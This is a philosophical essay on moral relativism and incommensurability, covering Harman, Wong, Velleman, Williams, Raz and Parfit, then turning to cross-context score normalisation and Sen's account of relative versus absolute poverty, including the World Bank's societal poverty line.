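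In Wong's view, moralities exist to promote cooperation and to give each person a coherent set of motives. A code that cannot do this is inadequate, so he does not conclude that every accepted code is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some of the resulting limits. Most people are somewhat self-interested, so any adequate morality must require them to return good for good. People also develop their sense of who they are and their ability to act effectively in personal settings such as the family, so no adequate morality can be wholly impersonal. Several moralities fit within these limits, and they often share values but prioritize them differently. Curry and his co-authors had the same impression of the sixty societies they studied.

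In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman asks how a mere custom could have moral authority. He compares "wrong" with "tall". A man can be tall by Mbuti standards but not by Kikuyu ones, and whether he is tall has no answer until someone specifies a comparison group. But "female circumcision is permissible among the Kikuyu" (Velleman's term for a practice others call genital cutting) could come from an anthropology textbook, and it gives no one a reason to act.

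He answers with an example about directions. "Washington Square is straight ahead" guides someone walking south down Fifth Avenue. "Washington Square is straight ahead of David Velleman at noon" states the same fact, but it helps a walker only if he knows that he is Velleman and that it is noon. Likewise, when Mbuti tell one another that the practice is wrong, they mean "wrong for us" and the remark guides them, while the ethnographer's report of the same fact does not.

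Velleman thinks such remarks have force because people need to live among others who can understand one another. To interpret others quickly, people have to converge on what to admire, resent and take seriously. A fact then has weight as a reason only within the way of life they share, just as a rock has weight only where there is gravity. He describes this part of the theory as speculative sociology, and readers may take it as an illustration of how a relativist theory could work.

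Bernard Williams rejected the idea that an ethical outlook is valid only relative to a society. His "relativism of distance", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, is about when we should appraise an outlook at all. A confrontation with another outlook is real if people could adopt it without losing their grip on reality, and notional if they merely know about it. Nobody today could adopt the outlook of a medieval samurai, so Williams thought it inappropriate to call that outlook just or unjust. On the last view, which comes from the philosophy of language and is associated with John MacFarlane, "polygamy is wrong" has the same content whoever utters it, but its truth depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it.

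| | What varies | What stays fixed | Can outsiders judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harman** | The moral demands that bind a person | The demand to be rational | Only by a morality that the agent accepts |
| **Wong** | The priority a true morality gives to each value | Limits set by human nature and by what morality is for | Yes, if a code breaks the limits |
| **Velleman** | Which facts are reasons for which acts | The need to be understood by others | They can call a way of life less advanced, but cannot give its members reasons from outside it |
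| **Williams** | Whether an appraisal is appropriate | The distinction between real and notional confrontations | Yes, if the outlook is a real option for them |
| **MacFarlane** | The truth of a moral claim | Its content | Yes, by their own standards |

### Applying relativism to itself

If morality contains no objective truths because nobody can settle basic moral disputes rationally, then by the same reasoning relativism seems not to be objectively true either, since philosophers have not settled their dispute about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies. Relativists can accept the conclusion and say that relativism is true in some philosophical frameworks and not in others, though this gives their opponents no reason to change their minds. Or they can argue that reason can settle questions about the nature of morality even if it cannot settle moral questions.

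The second reply is better, and the theories just described help support it. Harman's first assumption concerns demands on conduct. A theory about morality contains no such demands, so his argument does not imply that the theory is true only for people who accept it. Velleman denies that there are universal norms of action but says that norms for belief are a different matter. The objection therefore succeeds only against relativists who infer relativism directly from the failure to agree. Other relativists rely on further premises, such as Harman's claim about acceptance, and critics have to attack those premises.

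### Whether the two sides still disagree

Suppose one woman says that abortion is wrong and another says that it is not. If the first means "wrong by my standards" and the second means "not wrong by mine", both may be right and they have no dispute. Harman, who takes this objection to relativism from Charles Stevenson, answers that two relativists who argue about abortion presuppose that they share a morality. If they do, their disagreement is real. If they discover that they don't, they were talking past each other and should stop making the claim in that form. Velleman agrees that the Kikuyu and the Mbuti may not be disputing any proposition, but points out that they still have a practical disagreement about how to treat young women.

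MacFarlane's approach keeps more of the original dispute, because one woman accepts exactly what the other rejects. Nobody has to accept both contradictory claims, even though the approach may seem to call both women right. Anyone who assesses the claims does so by some standard, and by that standard one of them is false. The drawback is that neither woman can say that the other's claim is just as true as her own.

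Even if these replies work, people who argue about abortion don't usually seem to be talking about their own standards. Harman accepts that his theory may not describe what non-relativists mean. He compares the relativist with Einstein, who kept using the word "mass" after dropping a false assumption in its earlier use. The notes *What Is Harman Style Relativism* quote a similar comparison, which goes back to Stich. A speaker may wrongly believe that the grammar of her dialect holds for everyone, but what she says about correct sentences can still be true of her dialect.

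Several experiments have tested whether ordinary people assume a single moral truth. Researchers commonly describe two people who disagree about a moral question and ask whether at most one of them can be correct. In six studies reported in *Folk Moral Relativism*, Sarkissian, Park and colleagues found that participants gave apparently objectivist answers about people from their own culture, but increasingly relativist ones as the cultures or ways of life became more different from theirs. In the National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010), Joshua Knobe, a member of the team, explains their hypothesis that people are drawn to relativism to the extent that they open their minds to other perspectives.

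The results allow other readings. Participants may have assumed that two people from one culture share a moral framework, in which case their "objectivist" answers were not about all of humanity. Or they may have imagined that an act has a different purpose or different effects in a distant society, in which case their answers reflect context-dependence. Sousa, Allard and Piazza (2021) propose in *Folk moral objectivism* that people are objectivists about harmful acts that they perceive as unjust. If so, participants' answers would depend partly on whether they still saw injustice when the story was set in an unfamiliar society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are also more likely to be objectivists about robbery than about abortion, and they tend to treat a question as objective when they hold a strong view on it or think that most people agree.

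These studies bear on one argument against relativism. Some philosophers think objectivism has an advantage because it fits ordinary moral thought, and that advantage is smaller if ordinary thought is mixed. But even if everyone in a survey gave relativist answers, that would be evidence about what people believe and how they use the word "wrong", not evidence that slavery was ever right.

### Criticism and reform

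Most people regard the abolition of slavery in the United States as moral progress. Critics say that a relativist can call it only a change, since slavery was permissible by the earlier standards and impermissible by the later ones. The usual reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that abolitionists persuaded people to accept the implications of values they already held. On this view, what is true relative to a society depends on its fundamental standards, which most of its members may misunderstand. This answers part of Kagan's complaint that relativism never allows a society's code to be mistaken, because a reformer can be right while nearly everyone disagrees. But the reply helps only reformers whose society already has principles they can appeal to, so relativism still implies that abolitionists are wrong if their society's fundamental standards favour slavery.

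Harman bases standards on an agreement, which may also reflect unequal power. It may be prudent for weak members of a society to accept terms that a few strong ones dictate, but it is doubtful that their acceptance gives those terms moral authority. It is also not always clear which group's standards apply. Someone's religion may condemn abortion while her country's morality permits it, and no natural division of people into groups determines which of the two has authority over her.

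Velleman accepts much of the criticism. Westerners can point out any reasons to abandon female circumcision that they find already within the Kikuyu way of life. If it contains none, he says, Westerners cannot truly tell a Kikuyu mother that she has reason not to circumcise her daughter. He still allows that one way of life can be more advanced than another if it better helps its members understand one another. He insists that this is not a moral standard. Indeed, masters and slaves in a rigid slave society might understand one another's roles perfectly well.

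Velleman still expects shared ways of life to favour mutual benefit, and illustrates this with two people in a rowing boat. Each pulls one oar, so if either slacks off the boat goes in circles, and they settle on an effort that suits both. The example depends on the rowers needing each other equally. On a tandem bicycle, as Velleman notes, each rider is tempted to let the other do the work. Slavery is more like the tandem, except that one rider can use violence to make the other do the work.

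Williams's view seems weakest in the cases people most want to criticise. A modern reader could never become a samurai, but it is hard to see why that reader would be wrong to call it unjust to kill a passer-by to test a sword. People can understand how an outlook harmed its victims even if they could not live by it themselves.

Wong has the best answer to the objection, because his limits apply to every society. A code that made cooperation impossible or left people unable to act effectively would be inadequate however many people accepted it. Philippa Foot reached a similar position from the objectivist side. She held that the Nazi attempt to exterminate the Jews was wrong without qualification, and that some other moral judgements are true only relative to a society. But Wong's answer means that part of morality is no longer relative, and an objectivist will ask why human nature should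 settle so many moral questions but not the rest.

People sometimes defend relativism by saying that it encourages tolerance. Some studies find that relativists tend to be more tolerant, but relativism does not require tolerance. If moral truth varies between societies, "people ought to be tolerant" may be false in some of them. Wong once argued for tolerance from a further principle, that people should not interfere with others unless they could justify the interference to them. Relativism makes this principle rule out more interference, since a society that restricts its press for the good of the community may have no reason to accept a justification based on individual rights. But the argument for tolerance still depends on the principle, and a relativist has to explain why any given society should accept it.

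### Relativism without gaps, and gaps without relativism

None of these arguments shows that two good things can lack a ranking. Suppose people judge the care of an old parent by company and independence, and grade each from 1 to 5. Living with one's children scores 5 for company and 2 for independence, while living alone with a pension and paid help scores 2 for company and 5 for independence.

Suppose relativism is true and each village's code is correct for its own members. One village ranks arrangements by how much company they offer and uses independence only to break ties. Another ranks them by independence and uses company to break ties. The villages then rank some arrangements in opposite orders, but each can compare any two. Either one arrangement is better or, if they offer the same company and independence, they are equally good.

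We could replace the two codes with one that holds for everyone. Under this code, one arrangement is better than another if it is at least as good in both respects and better in one, and the two are equally good only if both grades match. The arrangement (5, 2) is then neither better nor worse than (2, 5), and they are not equally good. They are incommensurable, and this judgment doesn't refer to any society. Relativism and incommensurability are therefore logically independent.

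The example shows that Isaiah Berlin need not have conceded anything to relativism, even if values such as liberty and equality conflict in ways that reason cannot resolve, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he may have. Villagers who say that living with one's children is better overall are mistaken under the universal code wherever they live, whereas under relativism those in the first village are right.

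This also weakens Wong's argument from the best explanation. He says that universalists struggle to explain moral ambivalence because they deny that there are several basic values. But a universalist can accept several basic values and hold that the correct standard leaves some conflicts between them unranked. Reasonable people would then be unsure that their own priorities were the only right ones, because other priorities would also be acceptable. Such a universalist can also say that both ways of caring for parents are permissible, and that this is true everywhere.

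Wong can reply that a village's morality often requires one of these arrangements, not just permits it. The universalist can also explain some of those requirements, with Scanlon's principle that it is wrong to break a reasonable settled practice merely for one's own convenience. The two views still differ about a daughter in the first village who thinks her mother would be no worse off living alone. On Wong's view, she is wrong about which arrangement is better if the village's morality is adequate and puts company first. On the universalist's view, she may be right about that but still owe her mother a room, because her mother has relied on the custom.

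## Comparing achievements by the standards of their own context

People often compare things from different contexts by asking how good each one is by its own standard. A critic may call one poet's haiku a finer achievement than another poet's epic without having a standard for poems in general. Similarly, someone might say that families in one society look after their old people superbly, that the pensions and paid help in another are mediocre as such schemes go, and that old people are therefore better cared for in the first. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require weighing the company of family against the independence that pensions and paid help allow.

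The method works only if outsiders can apply a local standard correctly and success by that standard is worth something outside its own context. Raz defends both assumptions in *The Practice of Value*.

### How a value can begin in one place and apply everywhere

Raz's "special social dependence thesis" is that some values exist only if social practices sustain them or once did. His more general thesis is that, with some exceptions, all other values depend on these. For a practice to sustain a value, people must behave roughly as they would if they were aware of the value, and they must do so because they openly believe that the behaviour is worthwhile. They may still be wrong about what is good in it. For example, monks who copied books only to save their souls could have sustained the value of fine handwriting.

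Raz's main argument is that a form of art and its standard of success come into being together. Nobody understands what an opera is without some idea of what makes one good, such as the way its words and music enrich each other. Before there were operas, nothing could have this excellence. Raz finds it odd to suppose that when Haydn transformed the string quartet, he discovered a form of excellence that had always existed. He makes the same point about intimate friendship and the state.

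An opponent could say that culture only gives people access to values, as a walker needs certain concepts to appreciate a mountain that was already beautiful. Raz agrees about the mountain. He lists four classes of value that need no sustaining practice:

- the pleasures of the senses
- the beauty of nature
- many values that enable people to pursue other goods, including freedom and much of justice
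- the value of people themselves

He points out that people can be free without anyone realising it. The special thesis therefore applies mainly to the arts, institutions and personal relationships, and a society with no practice of respecting prisoners can still treat them unjustly.

The thesis does not make these values matters of convention. Lilies are a suitable birthday present partly because people think they are, but nobody explains their beauty by citing other people's opinions. Likewise, someone explaining the excellence of opera will talk about music, drama and human experience, not about how many people go. Nor does Raz have to approve of whatever a society admires. The practices that make friendship possible also make betrayal possible, and people can build a practice around something worthless or evil. Some values need a sustaining practice to exist, but such a practice is never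 enough to show that what people admire is good.

Raz says that once a value exists, it bears on everything. In a different book he argued that values are universal because they are intelligible, which requires that people can explain them without relying on references to particular individuals. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Value, Respect, and Attachment* raises a doubt about this test. Explanations of value come in chains, and it is unclear which link must be free of such references. Sometimes an example may be explanation enough, as when someone explains the beauty of a melody by humming it. The doubt matters less for comparing contexts than for Raz's theory, because an outsider can learn from examples too. A visitor who has seen several good Byzantine churches may be able to judge another one without a general account of what makes them good.

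### Finding the kind and applying its standard

Many people think that quite different ways of life are each good. Raz warns that this risks contradiction, because people may praise features of one culture that they would criticise in another. A relativist avoids the contradiction by confining each value to its own society. Raz instead divides evaluation into two stages, in which the judge first identifies the kind of thing in question and then asks how good it is by the standards of that kind.

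He applies this to an outstanding Byzantine church and a very good Gothic church in the Decorated style. Some features that make one good would make the other bad. Large windows filled with tracery make the Gothic church better, for instance, but they would leave a Byzantine church with little wall for its mosaics. A visitor can still praise both buildings consistently, because such windows count in favour of a building only as a Gothic church.

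His other example is criminal justice. In an adversarial system, the prosecution and the defence each present a case to a neutral court. Raz contrasts this with what he calls a prosecutorial system, apparently the type more often called inquisitorial, in which officials lead a single investigation. A judge who takes over the questioning of witnesses may be doing the job well under one system and badly under the other. Raz concludes that each system may be a good instance of its own kind, and neither worse than the other. He adds that respecting such differences does not excuse resisting reform, and that one system can sometimes borrow a remedy from the other.

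The courts example needs more care than the churches, because adversarial and inquisitorial systems share the purposes of convicting the guilty and sparing the innocent. If one system convicted many more innocent people than the other, its excellence as a system of its kind would be a poor defence. So we can judge a thing by the standards of its kind and still compare it with something else in another respect.

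Kinds also explain some differences that circumstances do not. Raz suspects that the facts are often too complicated for anyone to show the truth of the common claim that different forms of marriage were right for different times because conditions differed. The forms may simply be different good arrangements that no one society can combine. The relative-to-context argument applies to a family that takes in its elderly parents because there are no pensions. If pensions were introduced and the family kept living together, a defender could still say that a shared household is a good kind of family life, with its own standards.

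Things do not have to fit neatly into one kind. Raz describes Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood* as neither a novel nor a documentary. Readers judge it against the standards of both, and ask whether each departure from them is arbitrary or adds something. Other works refer to a kind ironically or seem to alternate between two kinds, like the drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit.

### From "good of its kind" to "good"

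So far the two stages yield only judgements such as "good as a Byzantine church". Raz rejects what he calls genre-relativism, the view that "good" means nothing without a kind attached. He holds that a good instance of its kind is good absolutely. Its membership of the kind is still the reason it is good, but the verdict is no longer limited to that kind. This step, which he calls detachment, separates his view from Philippa Foot's, since she had used evaluation by kinds to argue that evaluations are relative to points of view.

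Raz's brief defence of detachment is that people regularly make unrestricted judgements and he sees nothing wrong with them. This practice is some evidence that the judgements make sense, but it does not show that detachment is always safe. Many adjectives do not allow it: a large mouse is still a small animal. "Good" allows it when the kind is itself worth having. For example, the step from "good party" to "good way to spend an evening" depends on parties being good things to go to.

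Raz limits the two-stage process to kinds of goods, so he can accept this condition. He also says that being good of a good kind doesn't settle everything. A superb novel may be immoral because it advocates wanton violence, but that only sometimes makes it a worse novel.

Detachment lets us ask which of two churches is better, but there may be no answer. Raz warns in a note that works of different genres often cannot be ranked by their degree of excellence and are of "incommensurate value". He claims only that unrestricted judgements satisfy one precondition of comparison. The two churches share a property, being good, so both fall within the domain of "better". Ranking them would also require showing that one has more of that property than the other.

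### Williams, Korsgaard and Pippin reply

Raz's lectures became a book in 2003, with replies by Bernard Williams, Christine Korsgaard and Robert Pippin. In *On What Value, My Lord?*, Domazet (2009) sets out Raz's exchange with Williams while asking which values a judge may rely on when the law does not settle a case.

Williams did not understand what it meant for a value to exist. Raz had explained how a value comes into existence, but not what it means for the value to exist once the practice has gone. Williams illustrated the problem with liberal political values. Suppose these values came into existence in the eighteenth century and have since applied to everything, including the past. Medieval people then seem to have failed to notice values that applied to them, and Williams asked "what was wrong with the pre-modern world". He thought Raz could reach his main conclusions without any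 theory of when values exist.

According to Domazet, Raz answered that liberal political values apply only to particular kinds of political life, and that it would be senseless to debate them with King Arthur or a medieval pope. Domazet concludes that on political values Raz and Williams both end up as relativists. This goes too far, because Raz can say that a medieval kingdom falls outside the domain of liberal political values, much as numbers fall outside the domain of "tasty". That claim is true for everyone, so it is not relativism. He can also still criticise serfdom, because he does not think that freedom and justice depend on anyone's practices for their existence.

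But his answer requires him to distinguish freedom, which applied to medieval serfs, from the liberal freedoms, which did not. It also weakens the claim that a value bears on everything. The claim now means that anyone may use the value to judge whatever falls under it, and the practice may determine how much falls under it. Williams seems right that the two-stage process does not need the theory of existence. A modern visitor can judge a Byzantine church by Byzantine standards whether those standards have existed continuously or the visitor has revived them from books.

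Pippin doubted that reason could ever settle some of these disputes in favour of one side. He thought they were essentially political and that power would decide them. Raz agreed that political philosophy cannot heal deep social divisions. This concedes less than it may seem to, since one side can have better reasons and still fail to persuade the other. Domazet explains that the difference matters in court because, if a ruling expressed only one group's victory over another, it would be hard to say why the losing group should respect it.

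Korsgaard (2003), in *The Dependence of Value on Humanity*, concludes that humanity is the ultimate source of value. She draws on Immanuel Kant's idea that the fundamental characteristic of human beings is their power to set ends for themselves. People in all societies share this power even though their practices differ, so her view suggests a way to criticise a practice from outside, by asking how it treats the people whose choices give anything value. Raz can use much the same test, because he too holds that the value of people does not depend on social practices.

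### The relative-achievement argument

Relative achievement is how far something gets when measured against what its own context makes possible or expects. Someone who starts from Raz's two stages might offer the following argument, although Raz himself does not:

1. Each of two things reaches some level by the standard of its own context.
2. People can compare those levels.
3. If people can compare the levels, they can compare the things.
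4. So people can compare the things, even though no single standard covers both.

The conclusion is ambiguous until someone names a covering consideration. If it is "success by the standard of its own context", the argument is sound whenever the first two premises are true, but it establishes little. A superb limerick is more successful as a limerick than a dull epic is as an epic, but a critic might still think the epic is the more valuable poem. If the covering consideration is "value as a poem", the conclusion is more interesting, but the third premise needs a defence.

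The first premise can also fail. Raz thinks that practices often leave their own standards partly open. Readers may agree that imagination makes a novel better and still disagree about how much it matters compared with other merits. When the practice supports several accounts of a standard equally well, he says, people who hold incompatible accounts can both be right, just as two pianists can give different but equally good interpretations of a Schubert sonata. Some accounts are still wrong, and Raz has no doubt that Tolstoy was a better novelist than Elizabeth Gaskell. But a novel with very uneven merits may reach a high level on one acceptable account and a middling level on another. Comparisons are safest when they give the same result on every acceptable account of each standard.

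The second premise is harder to establish than it looks. Words like "outstanding" and "mediocre" apply in every tradition, but the standards behind them may differ in severity, just as a first-class degree may be harder to get at one university than at another. Using the same words therefore doesn't establish that the levels match. Turning the words into numbers would not remove this difficulty.

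### Parfit against Gray

The political philosopher John Gray made incommensurability central to his interpretation of Isaiah Berlin. Derek Parfit (1991), in *Isaiah Berlin*, accused him of confusing it with incomparability. Parfit used "incommensurable" in the weaker sense, for things without a precise common scale, so one of two incommensurable artists could still be clearly greater than the other.

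Parfit argues that masters from two different traditions may be roughly equal at a high level, without either being better or the two being exactly equal, and that both can still be better than minor figures in either tradition. Haydn and Tolstoy, for example, may be roughly equal in this way. Although no unit measures both quartets and novels, it is hard to deny that Haydn was a greater artist than a forgotten writer of serial romances.

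The example supports a limited version of the relative-achievement argument. We know that Tolstoy was far better than the forgotten novelist because they worked in the same tradition. If Haydn belongs in roughly the same class as Tolstoy, he was better than the forgotten novelist too. A rough match between Haydn and Tolstoy is enough for this conclusion because the gap between Tolstoy and the forgotten novelist is so large. The comparison doesn't show whether Haydn was better than Tolstoy.

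Parfit also used the point against Gray's claim that there can be no progress or decline from one tradition to another. If great work in one tradition gives way to poor work in the next, that is a decline, even if nobody could rank the best work of one tradition against the best of the other.

Gray developed his interpretation further in his 1995 book on Berlin, which refers to worthwhile forms of life "whose goodness is not commensurable by any universal standard", in a passage quoted in *Exchange with Tomaz Castello Branco*. The reviewer in Reason's *What's the Big Idea?* (1996) took Gray to mean that conflicting values are sometimes "incomparable by any rational measure". Inherited vocabulary may be part of the problem. According to The New York Review of Books, the book's account of incommensurability begins from an argument by Raz, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Raz's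 1986 work as an example of using "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably. *Pluralism and Liberalism* (Berlin and Williams, 1994) was a response to George Crowder's description of conflicts with no "common measure or ranking", a phrase that joins the two things Parfit wanted to separate.

Gray could reply that he was writing about worthwhile forms of life, and that Parfit's minor figures are irrelevant. But a form of life can be worthwhile and still be much less good than another. If no worthwhile form of life could be ranked against any other, one that was barely worth living could never be worse than a flourishing one from a different culture. Parfit's example makes that very hard to believe. Gray's view is more plausible for forms of life that are all flourishing, which Parfit's example does not rank.

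Berlin's letters mostly support Parfit. In a 1982 letter to the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, printed in *More Explaining*, he denied that every society is a uniquely wonderful product of the human spirit. He wrote that people may condemn Nazi, Soviet and Aztec culture by appealing to values common to all human beings, and he insisted that only some conflicts between values are impossible to remove. These remarks leave open whether he would have ranked two cultures he admired.

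### Difficulty for whom?

Parfit's masters are great by the standards of their arts. People also judge achievements by how difficult they were, which can give a different result. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford analyses an achievement as a difficult process through which a person competently, and not by luck, brings about some product. She explains an activity's difficulty by the effort it requires.

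One task can require very different amounts of effort from different people. A woman who has had a stroke may work for months to walk across a room. This is a great achievement given how difficult it is for her, but nothing unusual by the standard of how difficult it is for people in general. The opposite happens when a gifted pianist learns a hard sonata in a day with little effort. The performance looks like a major achievement by the general standard, because the sonata is difficult for almost everyone else, but a small one by the personal standard.

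Both measures are legitimate, but they suit different questions. A physiotherapist who wants to know how much credit the patient deserves for walking should consider how much effort it took. A concert promoter has good reason to ignore how long the pianist practised. The comparison goes wrong when someone judges the patient by the personal measure and the pianist by the general one, then concludes that they have achieved equally much.

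The difficulty of caring for old people is relevant to how much their carers have achieved. Suppose a poor family shares its food with a grandmother and can give her only one proper meal a day, while a rich city easily provides its pensioners with three. The family may well have achieved more, given what was possible for it, but the grandmother is still hungry. The family's poverty counts in its favour when we judge who deserves more admiration, but only explains the result when we compare how well old people are fed.

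### Choosing the comparison class

Even after someone has chosen between standards of quality and measures of difficulty, how highly an achievement rates depends on what it is compared with. The grandmother's family may do well compared with other families in a famine, about average compared with families in the same province over the past century, and badly compared with all families now alive. All three statements can be true, so anyone who uses one in an argument has to explain why that comparison class is the relevant one.

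Anything can look excellent if the comparison class is narrow enough. Every household, for example, is the best of those at its own address. Raz's account excludes such comparisons because it requires a kind to have a sustaining practice and a standard whose merits someone can explain, and no practice sustains the kind "household at this address". But his account still allows a good deal of choice about which kind to judge a work by. Raz says in a note that each kind has its own conditions of membership and that one work often belongs to several kinds. If the work is good as one kind and poor as another, its unrestricted standing may be indeterminate.

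Raz also mentions a special sort of genre, to which a work belongs if it ranks higher by that genre's standard than by any other's. Someone comparing two cultures could abuse this rule by always choosing the description that flatters one side, for instance by calling a badly run almshouse a good example of austere religious living. Raz points out that most genres have further conditions, and an obvious one here is that the residents chose to live austerely.

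Standards change over time as well. By his account, early Victorian novels developed into mid-Victorian ones as readers came to judge novels differently. A novel from the years between could be described as a late example of the older kind or an early example of the newer one. If both descriptions are reasonable but give different levels of achievement, an honest evaluator reports both.

The choice of comparison class should depend on the purpose of the comparison. If a charity wants to learn which families use scarce resources best, it should compare families with similar resources. A government choosing between two systems of care should compare what each would provide under the conditions the country will face, because a system that did brilliantly in a famine may do no better than others when food is plentiful.

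### Worthless kinds

A torturer who is patient, inventive and expert at keeping victims alive could reach the highest level by the standards of his trade, above the level an average nurse reaches by the standards of nursing. Applied without restriction, the relative-achievement argument would imply that the torturer's work is better than the nurse's, a conclusion nobody should accept.

The obvious fix is to limit the argument to worthwhile kinds. Raz has already done this for detachment, and he can also exclude torture, since the value of people does not depend on any practice. Parfit's example also assumes that composing music and writing novels are both worth doing. But this limit makes the argument less appealing, because the argument was meant to compare achievements using only local standards. Torturers' own standards will not show that torture is worthless, so someone has to judge the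 practice by a standard from outside it.

Excluding the plainly evil kinds is not enough either, because some worthwhile kinds may be worth more than others. An after-dinner speech and a funeral oration can both be excellent. But if the oration helps a family to grieve and the speech only fills ten pleasant minutes, being equally good examples of their kinds does not make them equally valuable. A good oration might even be worth more than the excellent after-dinner speech.

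A weaker argument survives these objections. Let A belong to one kind and B to another, and let V be the respect in which we are comparing them:

1. A reaches a higher level in its kind than B reaches in its own.
2. With respect to V, A's kind is worth at least as much as B's.
3. Nothing else affects how good A and B are with respect to V, and a higher level always makes a thing better.
4. So A is better than B with respect to V.

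We can't use this argument to compare A and B when A reaches the higher level but B's kind is worth more, or when neither kind is worth more and the two kinds are not equally worthwhile. If A and B reach the same level, we can call them equally good only if their kinds are equally worthwhile. Parfit's large gaps help with some of the remaining cases, since a masterpiece in a slightly less valuable art may still be better than a feeble work in a slightly more valuable one.

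Suppose the families who take in their parents do it superbly, and the pension scheme in the other society is only adequate. The families have the greater relative achievement. But we can't conclude that old people are better cared for in the families' society unless we also know that living with one's children is at least as worthwhile a way to spend old age as living independently with help. People who disagree about the two societies are likely to disagree about that as well.

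## Putting scores from different contexts on one scale

Suppose inspectors in two countries grade homes for old people from 0 to 100. Home X scores 70 in a country where the average is 50, and home Y scores 90 in a country where the average is 80. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average, is 10 in both countries.

X ranks higher if scores are measured by distance from the average. It is 20 points, or 2.0 standard deviations, above its country's mean, compared with only 1.0 standard deviation for Y. But Y ranks higher if scores are measured as a share of the maximum, with 0.9 against X's 0.7. Both calculations are correct, so anyone who wants to know which home is better has to choose between them.

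### Choosing a zero and a unit

Each method converts a raw score by subtracting a zero point and dividing by a unit:

*converted score = (raw score − zero) / unit*.

Distance from the mean is measured from the local mean in units of the local standard deviation. Share of the maximum is measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Other scales are just as easy to calculate, and each requires its own assumption before anyone can read the results as measures of how good the homes are.

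| Method | Zero | Unit | X | Y | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Distance from the mean** | Local mean | Local standard deviation | 2.0 | 1.0 | Average homes are equally good in both countries, and one standard deviation is the same improvement in both |
| **Share of the maximum** | 0 | 100 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Every score stands for the same quality in both countries |
| **Share of the gap between mean and maximum** | Local mean | 100 minus the local mean | 0.4 | 0.5 | Average homes are equally good in both countries, and so are perfect ones |

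The averages may differ by 30 points because homes in X's country are worse or because its inspectors are stricter. Subtracting the mean removes a distortion if the inspectors are stricter, but if the homes are worse, it removes a real difference in quality and raises X's relative score because other homes in its country are bad. The ranking also depends on the spread of scores. If the standard deviation in Y's country were 4 instead of 10, Y would be 2.5 standard deviations above its country's mean and would overtake X, although neither home had changed.

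Distance from the mean shows how far a home stands out in its own country. It is one way to compare levels reached under different standards, as the relative-achievement argument requires. But a daughter choosing a home for her mother, who could live in either country, needs to know what care a score of 70 or 90 stands for, and for that she needs a standard that is the same in both countries. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide for survey researchers, calls such a standard an anchor and warns that measurement without one is invalid or meaningless.

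### Sen on relative poverty

Economists and sociologists have similarly disagreed about what to hold fixed when they measure poverty. *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (Sen, 1983) describes surveys of York that applied one standard, based on food and other basic requirements, in different years. By that standard, the share of the working-class population in poverty fell from 31 per cent in 1936 to less than 3 per cent in 1951. The sociologist Peter Townsend used a poverty line tied to the level of state assistance and counted one in seven Britons as poor in 1960. He argued that need is relative because the necessities of life change as a society changes.

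Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, thought this approach had helped discredit the belief that Britain had abolished poverty. But a purely relative measure can fail to detect a disaster that affects everyone. Starvation was so widespread in the Netherlands in the winter of 1944–45 that comparing the poorest tenth with everyone else might have revealed little. A relative measure can also classify people as poor when they aren't. Sen says it would be absurd to call people poor because they can buy only one Cadillac a day when their neighbours can buy two.

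He distinguishes achieving less than others from achieving absolutely less because one has fallen behind them. For example, someone can enjoy an uncrowded beach only by knowing about it when most people don't. They want this advantage over others only because it gives them an empty beach. Similarly, Adam Smith wrote that in eighteenth-century England even the poorest respectable person would be ashamed to appear in public without leather shoes. People needed the shoes because others had them, but they wanted to avoid shame altogether, not just to be less ashamed than their neighbours.

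Sen concludes that poverty is absolute in terms of capabilities, meaning what people are able to do or be, but often relative in terms of the goods and income they need. A child in Britain might need a television to keep up at school when a child in Tanzania does not, although both have the same need for education. Sen judges the standard of living by capabilities, such as the ability to get about by bicycle, rather than by ownership or happiness. A disabled person may own a bicycle and be unable to ride it, and a cheerful person may be content without being able to go anywhere.

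This is context-dependence with a fixed standard. It also occurs within a society. Old or disabled people may need more money than others to get about and take part in community life, so two people with the same pension can have different standards of living.

The choice between relative and absolute poverty affects whether a transfer of income counts as reducing poverty. Suppose the poverty line is £100 a week, and someone with £102 gives £5 to someone with £50, leaving them with £97 and £55. Measures of inequality usually have to count any such transfer from richer to poorer as an improvement, a requirement called the Pigou–Dalton condition. If poverty were only a kind of inequality, it would therefore have fallen. Sen argues that it need not have, because if the line marks the income people need to take part in the life of their community, one more person is now below it.

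A critic could ask whether "appearing in public without shame" is the same capability everywhere. A rich society might shame people who can't afford foreign holidays. Sen's approach can count those people as deprived, since they suffer the shame, but the critic may think the society should change its attitude rather than raise their incomes. People still have to decide which capabilities matter, even if they hold capabilities fixed.

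### The societal poverty line

Applying Sen's idea across countries requires estimating how much income people need in each one. National poverty lines give some idea of the range. According to Our World in Data (2026), the poverty line in the United States is about $27.10 a day, while the comparable line in Ethiopia is $2.59.

The World Bank, which publishes global poverty figures, has an international line for extreme poverty and also a societal poverty line that rises with a country's income. The World Bank's *Societal poverty measures in the Poverty and Inequality Platform (PIP)* gives the formula in 2017 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices between countries:

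*societal line = max($2.15, $1.15 + 0.5 × median)*,

where the median is that of daily income or consumption in the country. If the median is $4 a day, the line is $3.15. If it is $40, the line is $21.15. Someone living on $10 a day is well above the line in the poorer country and has less than half of it in the richer one. The $2.15 is the international line, which acts as a floor so that everyone in extreme poverty also counts as poor by the societal measure. In June 2025, the World Bank (2025) switched to 2021 prices and raised the international line to $3.00.

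Between 1990 and 2019, extreme poverty fell by about 30 percentage points, to 9 per cent of the world's people, while societal poverty fell by about 20 points, to 28 per cent. The extreme poverty figure is more useful to a relief agency trying to prevent hunger, but it would be a poor guide to how many people are shut out of ordinary life in their own society.

Half the median is a rough substitute for the cost of a capability. Suppose every income halves in a country with a median of $20. The poverty line under the 2017 formula drops from $11.15 to $6.15, so a man whose income falls from $13 to $6.50 stays above it, even though he still needs shoes and has half as much money to buy them. Sen warned that needs do not adjust instantly when incomes change, and that average income alone is not enough to measure them.

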